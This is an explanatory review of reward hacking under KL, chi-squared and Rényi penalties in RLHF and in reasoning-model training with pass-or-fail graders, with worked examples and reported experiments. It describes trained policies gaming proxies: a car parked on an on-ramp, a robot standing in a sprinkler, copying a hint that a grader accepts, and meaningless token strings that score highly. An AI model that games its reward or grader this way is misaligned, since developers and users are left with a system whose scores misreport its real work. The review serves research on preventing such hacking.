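The guarantee is positive only if g is greater than √(1 − r²) times √χ². Since √χ² is the greatest proxy gain possible at the policy's divergence, the policy has to achieve about 44% of that maximum for a correlation of 0.9, 80% for 0.6 and 95% for 0.3.

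In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.61. The theorem guarantees that the policy with a threshold of 1 raises average true utility by at least 0.24, and the actual rise is 0.43. For the KL-optimal policy, the theorem allows a fall of up to 0.29, and the actual fall is 0.26.

Developers can turn the theorem into a training objective by maximizing the proxy reward minus λ·√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of U times √(1 − r²). The bound is zero for the reference policy, so the policy that maximizes the bound has at least as much true utility as the reference policy, though it may not have more. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, because some of the variation in reward comes from starting situations that the policy can't affect.

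### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires both rewards to have finite variance. A reward whose tail probability falls as 1/x³ qualifies, but one whose tail probability falls as 1/x² doesn't. The policy also can't take any action that the reference policy never takes, since even one would make the chi-squared divergence infinite.

The correlation is harder to know, because calculating it exactly requires the true reward. For a learned reward model, Laidlaw and colleagues show that accuracy on the reference policy's behavior is enough to guarantee a minimum correlation. If the model's mean squared error on that behavior is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

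But estimating that error from a sample brings back the problem of heavy tails. Suppose U and V agree perfectly except on a one-in-a-billion answer, which the proxy overrates by a million standard deviations of V. A sample of 1,000 answers would almost certainly show a correlation of 1. The real correlation is about 0.03, because the rare answer multiplies the variance of U by about 1,000. A developer who trusted the sample would set λ near zero and lose the protection.

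### Penalizing states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues also have the penalty compare *occupancy measures* instead of the probabilities of actions in each situation, which RLHF compares. An occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less.

Their clearest example uses a simulator in which a policy chooses insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on states increases because the reference policy rarely produces those glucose levels, while a penalty on actions barely increases.

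Small differences accumulate over many doses. As a simplified example, suppose each dose independently follows a bell curve, and the trained policy lowers the average dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is then 0.005 nats per dose. After 500 doses, the total is lower on average by 50 times the standard deviation of a single dose, while chance alone would typically move it by about 22 times. The KL divergence between the two distributions of the total is 2.5 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 147.

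Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of divergences including KL and chi-squared, penalizing the average divergence between the trained and reference policies' actions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward at any penalty strength. In their example, an agent in a good state can move to a bad state from which it cannot return, and the proxy ranks the bad state higher. Suppose the reference policy moves to the bad state with probability 0.1% per step, and the trained policy with probability 0.2%. The KL divergence is then only 0.0004 nats for each step in the good state. But over a long run in which each step counts 0.1% less than the one before, the bad state's share of the weighted time rises from half to two-thirds.

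Cohen and colleagues recommend adding up the KL divergence over all steps instead of averaging it, which would also catch slow drift. The total for actions is never smaller than the KL divergence between the states the two policies have reached at a given time. But the total also includes every harmless difference in how the policy acts.

The two kinds of penalty are identical for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because the policy doesn't choose the prompt and the interaction ends with the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where each reply from a person or a program changes the situation.

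### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. An unpenalized policy parked a car on an on-ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. In a pandemic simulator, the policy set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. The other three were the insulin simulator, a chatbot, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

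The occupancy measures of complex policies can't be calculated directly, so the researchers trained another network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A well-trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio, which they converted into a penalty on each step.

The table gives the median true reward and standard deviation over five training runs, using the best strength the researchers tried for each type of penalty. Higher rewards are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

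| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Best KL on states | Best chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 ± 3.5 | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −1.15 ± 0.05 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 ± 6.9 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −10.68 ± 0.15 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 ± 2 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | Same as on actions | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
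| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 ± 0.14 | 6.33 ± 0.11 | 7.62 ± 0.06 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

(The 7.62 for the tomato task comes from the paper's full results. Its summary gives 7.07, from a penalty strength that wasn't the best one.)

Every type of penalty prevented the worst hacking, but in the insulin and pandemic simulators, a KL penalty on actions gave essentially no improvement over the reference policy. Moving the penalty from actions to states produced most of the gain. For insulin, this raised the true reward from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching from KL to chi-squared then added only 1.3. In the pandemic simulator, KL on states did better than any chi-squared penalty, although its results varied more between runs.

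Switching from KL to chi-squared while still penalizing actions hardly helped outside the chatbot task. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL on the traffic task (−1.29) and slightly worse on the pandemic (−12.29), insulin (−74.8) and tomato (6.24) tasks. The tomato task was the only one where a chi-squared penalty on states did much better than a KL penalty on states.

How much improvement a penalty allows depends on the reference policy. Policies trained directly on the true reward scored −0.93 on traffic and −43.4 on insulin, and the best penalized policies achieved about 85% of those improvements over the reference policy. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward reached −2.65, and the best penalized policy achieved only about a fifth of that improvement.

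The chatbot results are the most relevant to RLHF. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and trained against a 70-million-parameter proxy, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. GPT-4o-mini also compared each trained policy's answers with the reference policy's. The median win rate was slightly higher with chi-squared (52.8%) than with KL (51.5%), and the best runs were also close, at 54.0% for chi-squared and 53.8% for KL. But one of the five KL runs collapsed to 11.9%, while the worst chi-squared run won 52.0%.

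Chi-squared was also easier to tune. It improved the chatbot's gold score at five penalty strengths covering a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two neighboring strengths. This matters because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength, which real developers couldn't do.

None of these environments tests the theorem about heavy tails, because the researchers didn't measure the tails of the rewards. They also had to limit the discriminator's penalty to keep training stable, and they left out the most extreme 1% at each end when they estimated the chi-squared divergence. Both changes weaken the penalty for the rare behavior that chi-squared is meant to discourage.

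### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same idea of correlation, but they look for the policy that does best under the least favorable reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They plan for this worst case because many reward functions have that correlation, and any of them could be the true one.

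With rewards rescaled as before, the worst possible change in true utility is

r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

A reward that has correlation r with the proxy equals r times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with it. The first term is the policy's gain from the part shared with the proxy. The change in the policy's behavior has a total squared size of χ², of which g² raises the proxy. In the worst case, the rest lowers true utility as much as possible. A policy can therefore improve its guarantee by avoiding changes that don't raise the proxy.

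This bound is exact for the worst case, so it can't be lower than the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. In the three-answer example, it raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.24 to 0.43, which is the true figure. But both bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √(1 − r²)·√χ², so the new bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies.

Liu and colleagues trained policies in the same five environments. Their method achieved better worst-case rewards than the chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is unsurprising because it optimizes the worst case directly. Its true reward stayed competitive. In a broader test on traffic and pandemics, they drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, their policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less.

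Some of the improvement came from training the discriminator more thoroughly. With only this change, the earlier method had better worst-case performance, and its policy spent much less time in states that the reference policy never visited. So at least part of the earlier method's weakness came from poor estimates of the density ratio.

Another version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Its advantage is that people can read the worst-case weights to see which features the policy neglects. This version lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features that weren't available during training.

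Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case reward. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

### Rényi divergence

KL and chi-squared both have a place in the Rényi family of divergences. For an order α above 1,

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1))·ln( average of (π/π₀)^(α−1) )

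where the average is over what the trained policy does. KL is the limit at α = 1. At α = 2 the divergence is ln(1 + χ²), and at an infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Increasing α never makes the divergence smaller.

The power-law example shows how much the order matters:

| Order α | Threshold at 1,000 | Threshold at 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (KL) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
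| 1.2 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 11.5 | 18.4 |
| Infinite (largest density ratio) | 16.1 | 29.9 |

At α = 1.2, the divergence still shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, so a small budget fails just as it does with KL. Above 1.5, the divergence grows, and the policies in the example soon exceed any fixed budget. In general, a budget of order α limits the average reward if the average of |U|^(α/(α−1)) is finite under the reference policy. For α = 2, the variance must be finite. If the probability of a reward above x falls as 1/x², the order must be above 2, and if it falls as 1/x^1.5, the order must be above 3. A limit on the largest density ratio bounds the average for any reward whose average is finite under the reference policy.

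Zhang and colleagues prove a limit for heavy tails that fall faster than every power law. They assume that the reward's distance from its average exceeds x with a probability of at most 2·exp(−(x/C)^θ), where C sets the scale and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. (Their formal condition is slightly stronger.) For any α above 1, the gain in average reward is then at most

C·( (2·(D_α + c))^(1/θ) + 2 )

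where c depends on α and θ. At any fixed budget, this limit is finite, even for θ below 1, where KL fails.

The theorem shows that the gain is finite, but its bound is too large to be useful. With θ = 0.5 and α = 2, the conditions in the proof make c about 9.1. The formula then allows a gain of about 335·C at zero divergence, where the policy is identical to the reference policy and gains nothing. The simpler inequality with σ·√χ² correctly gives zero in that case.

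The order α also changes the form of the best policy within a budget, which becomes π₀·(U − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards U above the threshold t. An answer 4 points above the threshold gets a density ratio 1,024 times that of an answer 1 point above it at α = 1.2, 4 times at α = 2, and twice at α = 3. At infinite order, both answers get the same ratio, and the policy is a quantilizer.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar divergence at every order. For the best of 100 answers, the divergence is 3.62 nats with KL, 3.92 at α = 2 and 4.61 at infinite order. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that, under the tails they assume, the reward from best-of-N sampling can't grow without limit at a fixed N. A very large difference between KL and the higher orders, as in the last column of the table, would suggest that a policy relies on rare answers.

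### Experiments with heavy-tailed rewards

The gold score had collapsed under a KL penalty in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They repeated these experiments with Rényi penalties of every whole-number order from 2 to 10, keeping everything else the same, including the penalty weight of β = 1. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters, the proxy had 0.5 billion, and a separate 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. They tested the policy on 128 new prompts every 10 steps, for up to 1,500 steps.

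With every Rényi order tested, the gold score generally rose and then leveled off instead of collapsing. The same pattern appeared when random noise was added to make the rewards heavy-tailed. The results are published as curves, so there are no final scores to compare.

In another experiment, the heavy tail came from weaknesses in the reward model. The policy sent token codes directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, without the prompt, so training could find meaningless sequences that scored very highly. A second reward model then scored the decoded text. With a KL penalty, the optimized reward kept rising, while the second model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and leveled off, and very high rewards were less common, especially at order 4.

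These results agree with the theory, but they don't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL, so β = 1 is a stronger penalty at higher orders. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. Comparing each order at its own best β, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, would be a fairer test.

These divergences are also difficult to estimate, because a few rare answers can account for nearly all of the total. Zhang and colleagues estimated theirs from only 16 prompts during evaluation. For the power-law policy with a threshold of one million, an estimate from 1,000 answers would almost always be close to zero, when the true chi-squared divergence is 100 million. A penalty can still discourage a rare answer whenever it comes up in training, but developers couldn't rely on such an estimate to check that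 the policy is within its budget.

### Combining KL and chi-squared

A pure chi-squared penalty can give zero probability to every answer whose reward is below the threshold, which reduces variety. Methods that train on preference pairs without a reward model infer an answer's reward from its density ratio, so they cannot distinguish the rewards of these answers, which all have a ratio of zero.

Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimization avoids this by adding the KL and chi-squared penalties. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the derivative of the combined penalty as ln ρ + 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the density ratio. The logarithm dominates for answers that become much rarer, so they keep some probability, as under KL. When an answer becomes much more likely, 2ρ dominates, and the ratio grows only linearly with the reward. Wu and colleagues report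 that Huang and colleagues found this combination more robust to overoptimization than KL alone.

Wu and colleagues' own result is about how quickly a policy can learn from new preference labels. They prove that, for a broad class of penalties including KL and the combined one, the policy's total shortfall from the best policy under the *same* penalty grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Because the shortfall is measured separately for each penalty, the result doesn't show which penalty gives better answers.

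### When limiting the proxy isn't enough

The Rényi theorem limits the gain in proxy reward but doesn't cover true utility. If the proxy is uncorrelated with true utility, a policy can use its whole divergence budget to exploit error in the proxy, and true utility may not rise. If the correlation is negative, raising the proxy can lower true utility. The penalty limits the damage, but any improvement in true utility has to come from the proxy.

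For a single prompt, a positive correlation between U and V guarantees that average true utility rises if the chi-squared penalty is strong enough that the best policy gives every answer some probability. The policy's density ratio is then a linear function of U, so average true utility rises in proportion to the covariance of U and V. The guarantee no longer holds when the penalty is weak enough that the policy drops some answers, because the policy then favors the highest-scoring answers, where the correlation may be negative even if it is positive overall.

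Like quantilizers, higher-order penalties also block rare good behavior. If the reference model solves a hard problem once in a million tries, a policy can solve it 9.5% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 nat, but at most 0.13% of the time at a chi-squared divergence of 1.72.

Raising the order of the Rényi divergence does not increase the penalty on a policy that hacks constantly. If the policy gives only answers from a set with total probability p under the reference model, and keeps the reference model's relative proportions among them, its Rényi divergence is ln(1/p) at every order. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment was close to this case, because it stayed silent in nearly every conversation.

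Their theorem about imitators has the same implication. It bounds the KL divergence of a reward-seeking policy by bounding the density ratio, so the same bound holds for Rényi divergence of every order. A Rényi budget above that bound therefore allows the same policy, even if the budget caps the largest density ratio.

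## Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the KL penalty. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding, and bases the reward only on whether the answer passes. A pass-or-fail grader can't score a hack far above a good answer, so the extreme rewards in Kwa and colleagues' proof can't occur. But the grader can still pass wrong answers, and without a KL penalty the training objective rewards them the same as right ones.

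### What developers report

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains why its developers removed the KL penalty. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the starting model. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from where it started, so the developers concluded that "this restriction is not necessary". To avoid the hacking that a learned reward model can allow, they instead gave 1 point for a final answer that matched the correct one and −1 for any other.

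A model trained with DAPO, which omits the KL penalty, scored 50% on AIME 2024, a math competition, compared with 30% for a model trained with a basic version of GRPO. The DAPO paper lists how much several other changes contributed to this gain but doesn't test the removal of the penalty separately, so the result doesn't show that removing it helped.

*DAPO* still limits how fast the policy can change. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% between one batch of sampled answers and the next. The rule doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many batches, because 56 such increases in a row multiply a probability by about a million.

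*MiMo* (2025), from Xiaomi, also removes the KL penalty, which it describes as a way to unleash the model's full potential without making training less stable. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, calls the removal common practice and reports that it "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 as another model trained without the penalty, but note that the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty or none at all could work better in mathematics.

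Some reasons for omitting the KL penalty are purely practical. The penalty requires keeping a second model in memory, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and math problems, was trained without it because both models wouldn't fit on the two available GPUs.

These reports don't show what the whole industry does. *DAPO* points out that OpenAI and DeepSeek left key training details out of their accounts of earlier reasoning models, and a laboratory that publishes nothing about its KL term may or may not use one.

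Removing the penalty can also make training fail. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Training easily collapsed without a penalty, but a β of 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength, scoring one standard deviation above the group's average offsets roughly 10,000 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty probably steadied the updates rather than keeping the policy near the reference model. The researchers thought the collapse might be specific to this kind of task.

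A KL term doesn't always penalize distance from the original model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, but the KL term in those experiments penalized distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch of answers. It kept each update small but didn't limit how far the policy could move over time.

### What bounded errors change

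Let M be the width of the range that the error X can take. If a grader passes every right answer and some wrong ones, X is always 0 or 1, so M is 1. If it also fails some right answers, X can be −1 as well, and M is 2. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states a limit on how far the gap between average proxy reward and average true utility can move from its value under the reference policy:

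change in the gap ≤ M·√(KL/2)

The gap is the average of X. When a quantity has a range of width M, moving a share of the probability from some answers to others changes its average by at most M times that share. By Pinsker's inequality, the share is at most √(KL/2), so the average changes by at most M√(KL/2). The light-tail guarantee from earlier gives the same limit when applied to the error with σ = M/2.

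At 0.02 nats, the gap can move by at most 0.1M, which is a useful limit. At 2 nats, the limit is M, which is already the largest possible change, so the limit of 2.2M at 10 nats doesn't rule anything out.

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of the reference policy's answers. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference policy, the inequality limits this rate to 12%, though the true maximum is about 5.4%. A policy that gives only wrong answers that pass has a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. So when the grader's errors are bounded, a tiny divergence can't produce a huge average reward, but a moderate divergence is enough for the policy to fail completely.

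Wahi also shows that staying close to the reference policy doesn't help if the proxy overrates something that policy already does often. In an example with five possible outputs, the proxy gives its highest score to the most common output, which is worthless, so true utility falls from the start of optimization.

### The ideal policy inherits the reference model's mistakes

With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilt formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), relative to failing ones. So the log odds of passing rise by exactly 1/β, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes in a study of image generators.

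Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers to a problem are right, 2% are wrong but pass anyway, and 78% fail. The ideal policy for each β is then:

| β | Right | Wrong but passed | Failed | KL in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0 |
| 1 | 39.5% | 3.9% | 56.6% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 6.1% | 32.4% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 88.8% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 1.37 |
| Close to 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 1.51 |

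The probabilities of right answers and of wrong answers that pass grow by the same factor, so wrong answers always make up 1/11 of passing answers. Accuracy rises toward 91% as β shrinks, and the divergence never exceeds ln(1/0.22), or 1.51 nats. The weakest penalty gives the best ideal policy here because nothing scores more than a right answer. A low β was disastrous in the first section's example because the hack scored more than the good answer.

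The 1/11 share applies to a single problem. Li and colleagues point out that the share pooled over many problems can change, because training raises the pass rate more on some problems than on others. Suppose half of the problems are like the one above, and on the other half the reference policy gives a right answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer that passes 2% of the time. Wrong answers initially make up 16% of all those that pass. With β close to 0, answers to the hard problems pass as often as answers to the easy ones, and the pooled share rises to 38%. The same grader therefore does more damage on problems that the reference model rarely solves.

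Setting β to exactly zero is different from making it very small. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β is zero, the objective makes no reference to the starting model. A policy that is always right earns the maximum reward, and so does one that always gives wrong answers the grader accepts. Whether training ends up near the first or the second depends on the path it takes.

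### How problems that share a network affect each other

In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, but not when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. This difference arose because the same network answers every problem.

Training compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If the network passes a fraction p of the time, an answer that passes scores 1 − p above average, and an answer that fails scores p below it. Suppose the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction u of the problems. If the network gives that answer equally often everywhere, and each update affects all problems equally, the total push on it is proportional to

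u·(1 − p) − (1 − u)·p = u − p

The wrong answer becomes more common if the checker accepts it on a larger share of problems than the network currently passes. If the checker accepts it on 60% of problems, it becomes more common when the network passes 50% of the time and less common when the network passes 80% of the time. A wrong answer that the checker accepts on every problem never becomes less common. The formula is only a rough guide to the direction of change, because real networks don't meet these simple conditions and Li and colleagues found other effects of about the same size.

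They tested this explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then no longer mattered. Even when all 64 accepted it, the copies reached 96% accuracy, and wrong answers became a smaller share of the answers that passed.

The training method also had a large effect. With GRPO, the share of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on one problem and rose by 66 points when it worked on all of them. With plain gradient steps, accuracy was 93% in the first case and zero in the second.

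Adding a KL penalty brought the network back toward the ideal policy, but this did not always help. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training without the penalty removed the wrong answers. A penalty of β = 0.3 stopped this and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. The penalty preserves the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers, which helps only if training would otherwise make the mix worse.

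Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a checker that accepted two wrong answers on each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to each. Both repairs fix the same number of errors. But accuracy was 99% when the checker stopped accepting the shared wrong answer and 91% when it stopped accepting the specific ones, and tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 points. The reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer could not have used the training scores to tell which repair was better.

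These results come from a two-layer network with about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its training data. Nobody has yet measured how widely the accepted errors are shared for a real language model and grader.

### Errors that the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, found a much larger departure from the ideal policy in a real but small language model. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint always passed.

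They first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that fail. If the model reproduced that mixture, the ideal policy would be correct half the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint passes on every prompt, like the shared wrong answer in the multiplication experiment, and is probably also easier to learn than the rules.

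In their theory, hacking can also reinforce itself, because as hacks make up more of the passing answers, they contribute more to each update. In a simpler simulation, they varied the initial share of passing answers that were hacks. At 10%, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Watching training more closely can't solve this. Suppose two answers to a problem both pass, and only one is right. If the other were the right one instead, the grader would still pass both, and every reward, gradient and sampled answer would have the same probability. A monitor can't distinguish the two cases from that data alone, and any correction based only on it that made the wrong answer less likely in one case would make the right answer less likely in the other.

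Moya and colleagues conclude that regularization can't guarantee fewer hacks without also losing right answers. This conclusion covers the KL penalty, but it concerns guarantees that must hold for every possible pattern of grader errors. A developer may have evidence from outside the training record that the reference model favors right answers, and can use that evidence by applying a KL penalty.

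Their remedy is to check some of the passing answers for real correctness. They compute the update that would make the detected hacks rarer, then remove the part that would change the overall pass rate. If the grader never fails a right answer, this correction makes right answers more common by exactly as much as it makes hacks rarer. The model reached 97.2% accuracy when they checked every passing answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. A program can check this digit task perfectly, but an expert may need hours to check a long proof or a large software change.

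### Why resetting the reference model helps

Developers can also keep a KL penalty but reset the reference model to the current policy as training proceeds. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization task, these resets beat every fixed penalty for one model. In the idealized theory, resets only match a weaker penalty, so the advantage must come from the path that training takes.

The measurements suggest how the resets help. After each reset, the reward and the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the network, both rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's current answers, so the next round started with a better proxy. For this to work, training had to continue for a while after the reward stopped rising. A weaker fixed penalty lets the policy move just as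 far, but without these periods in which the gradient shrinks.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, which holds even when the reward is perfect. Ordinary training can make a model almost stop producing the best answer while its average reward keeps rising, which they call coverage collapse.

Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, a sixth of the time, a decent answer, worth 0.9, two-thirds of the time, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.77. A basic gradient step changes each answer's score inside the network in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. This product is larger for the decent answer (0.089) than for the best one (0.039) because the model gives the decent answer four times as often. The decent answer's score rises so much faster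 that the best answer's probability falls. Under the tilt formula, however, the best answer's probability would always rise relative to the decent one's.

Huang and colleagues construct a case where the starting model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, and prove that training makes that answer exponentially rare and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy get close to the best possible reward pulls it back only after the best answer has nearly vanished.

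With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round. The policy moves only a short way each round, which keeps the best answer reasonably common, and it can still reach the optimum over many rounds. For a simplified class of models that learn on top of fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and steps needed depends on how often the starting model gives the best answer.

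On a single problem with a pass-or-fail grader, the average reward is the probability of passing, so coverage can't collapse while the average reward rises. Across many problems, coverage can still collapse on some while others improve. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition math with a rule-based reward and no regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

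Resets make optimization more efficient, but they don't correct the grader. If the grader passes wrong answers, more efficient optimization may find those answers sooner.

### Penalizing sharp rewards

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the gradient. Two nearly identical answers should have similar true utilities, so if the proxy scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one. A large gradient is a sign that the policy is in a region with such sharp differences.

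To penalize large gradients, the program computes the gradient, moves the network's parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to move the parameters to make the gradient smaller. This lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the answers.

The researchers compared the methods on grade-school math, with either a rule-based checker or a small language model as the judge. The table gives test accuracy for two model sizes.

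| Training method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, it raised accuracy for both models and prevented the larger one from failing almost completely. This supports dropping the penalty when the grader is reliable, but not when it is another language model. Gradient regularization did best in all four cases, although the 1.5-billion-parameter figures appear to come from single runs.

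The rule-based reward gave points for the right format as well as the right answer, and without regularization the smaller model focused too much on the format.

### Whether training stays close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a policy near its starting point even without a penalty, because the policy learns only from answers it already gives. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy answers from elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

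When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved less in KL divergence and had lost much less of its earlier abilities. Divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in this loss among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification test.

In the image test, the network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by answering with any digit of the same parity. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's existing behavior preserved even more than reinforcement learning did. The advantage therefore seems to come from how close the new behavior is to the old, not from reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the original among those that solve the task.

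Later results are more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved the model less and caused less forgetting than supervised training, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance in a small test, and found that reinforcement learning moved the model about as far as a harsh form of supervised training but caused far less forgetting. *DAPO* justified removing the KL penalty partly on the grounds that reasoning models do move far from their starting point.

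Staying close to the reference model on the new task may not protect other abilities either. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a KL penalty measured on the current task prevents forgetting only if the old tasks use similar data. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested two approaches during reinforcement learning on math: a KL penalty, at three strengths, and mixing in some of the model's earlier training data. None of the penalties matched the mixture's combination of math performance and retained general knowledge.

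The digit-replacement model is also evidence against the idea that training finds the closest solution. The closest policy whose answers all pass would have been right about half the time, but the trained model was right 2.2% of the time.

Most of this research measures forgetting rather than reward hacking. Shenfeld and colleagues used forward KL, which barely changes when a policy starts giving a bizarre answer that was rare in the starting model. Reverse KL penalizes such answers more, but it stays small when a policy shifts to a hack that was already common. If the starting model copies the hint 30% of the time, a policy that always copies it has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats.
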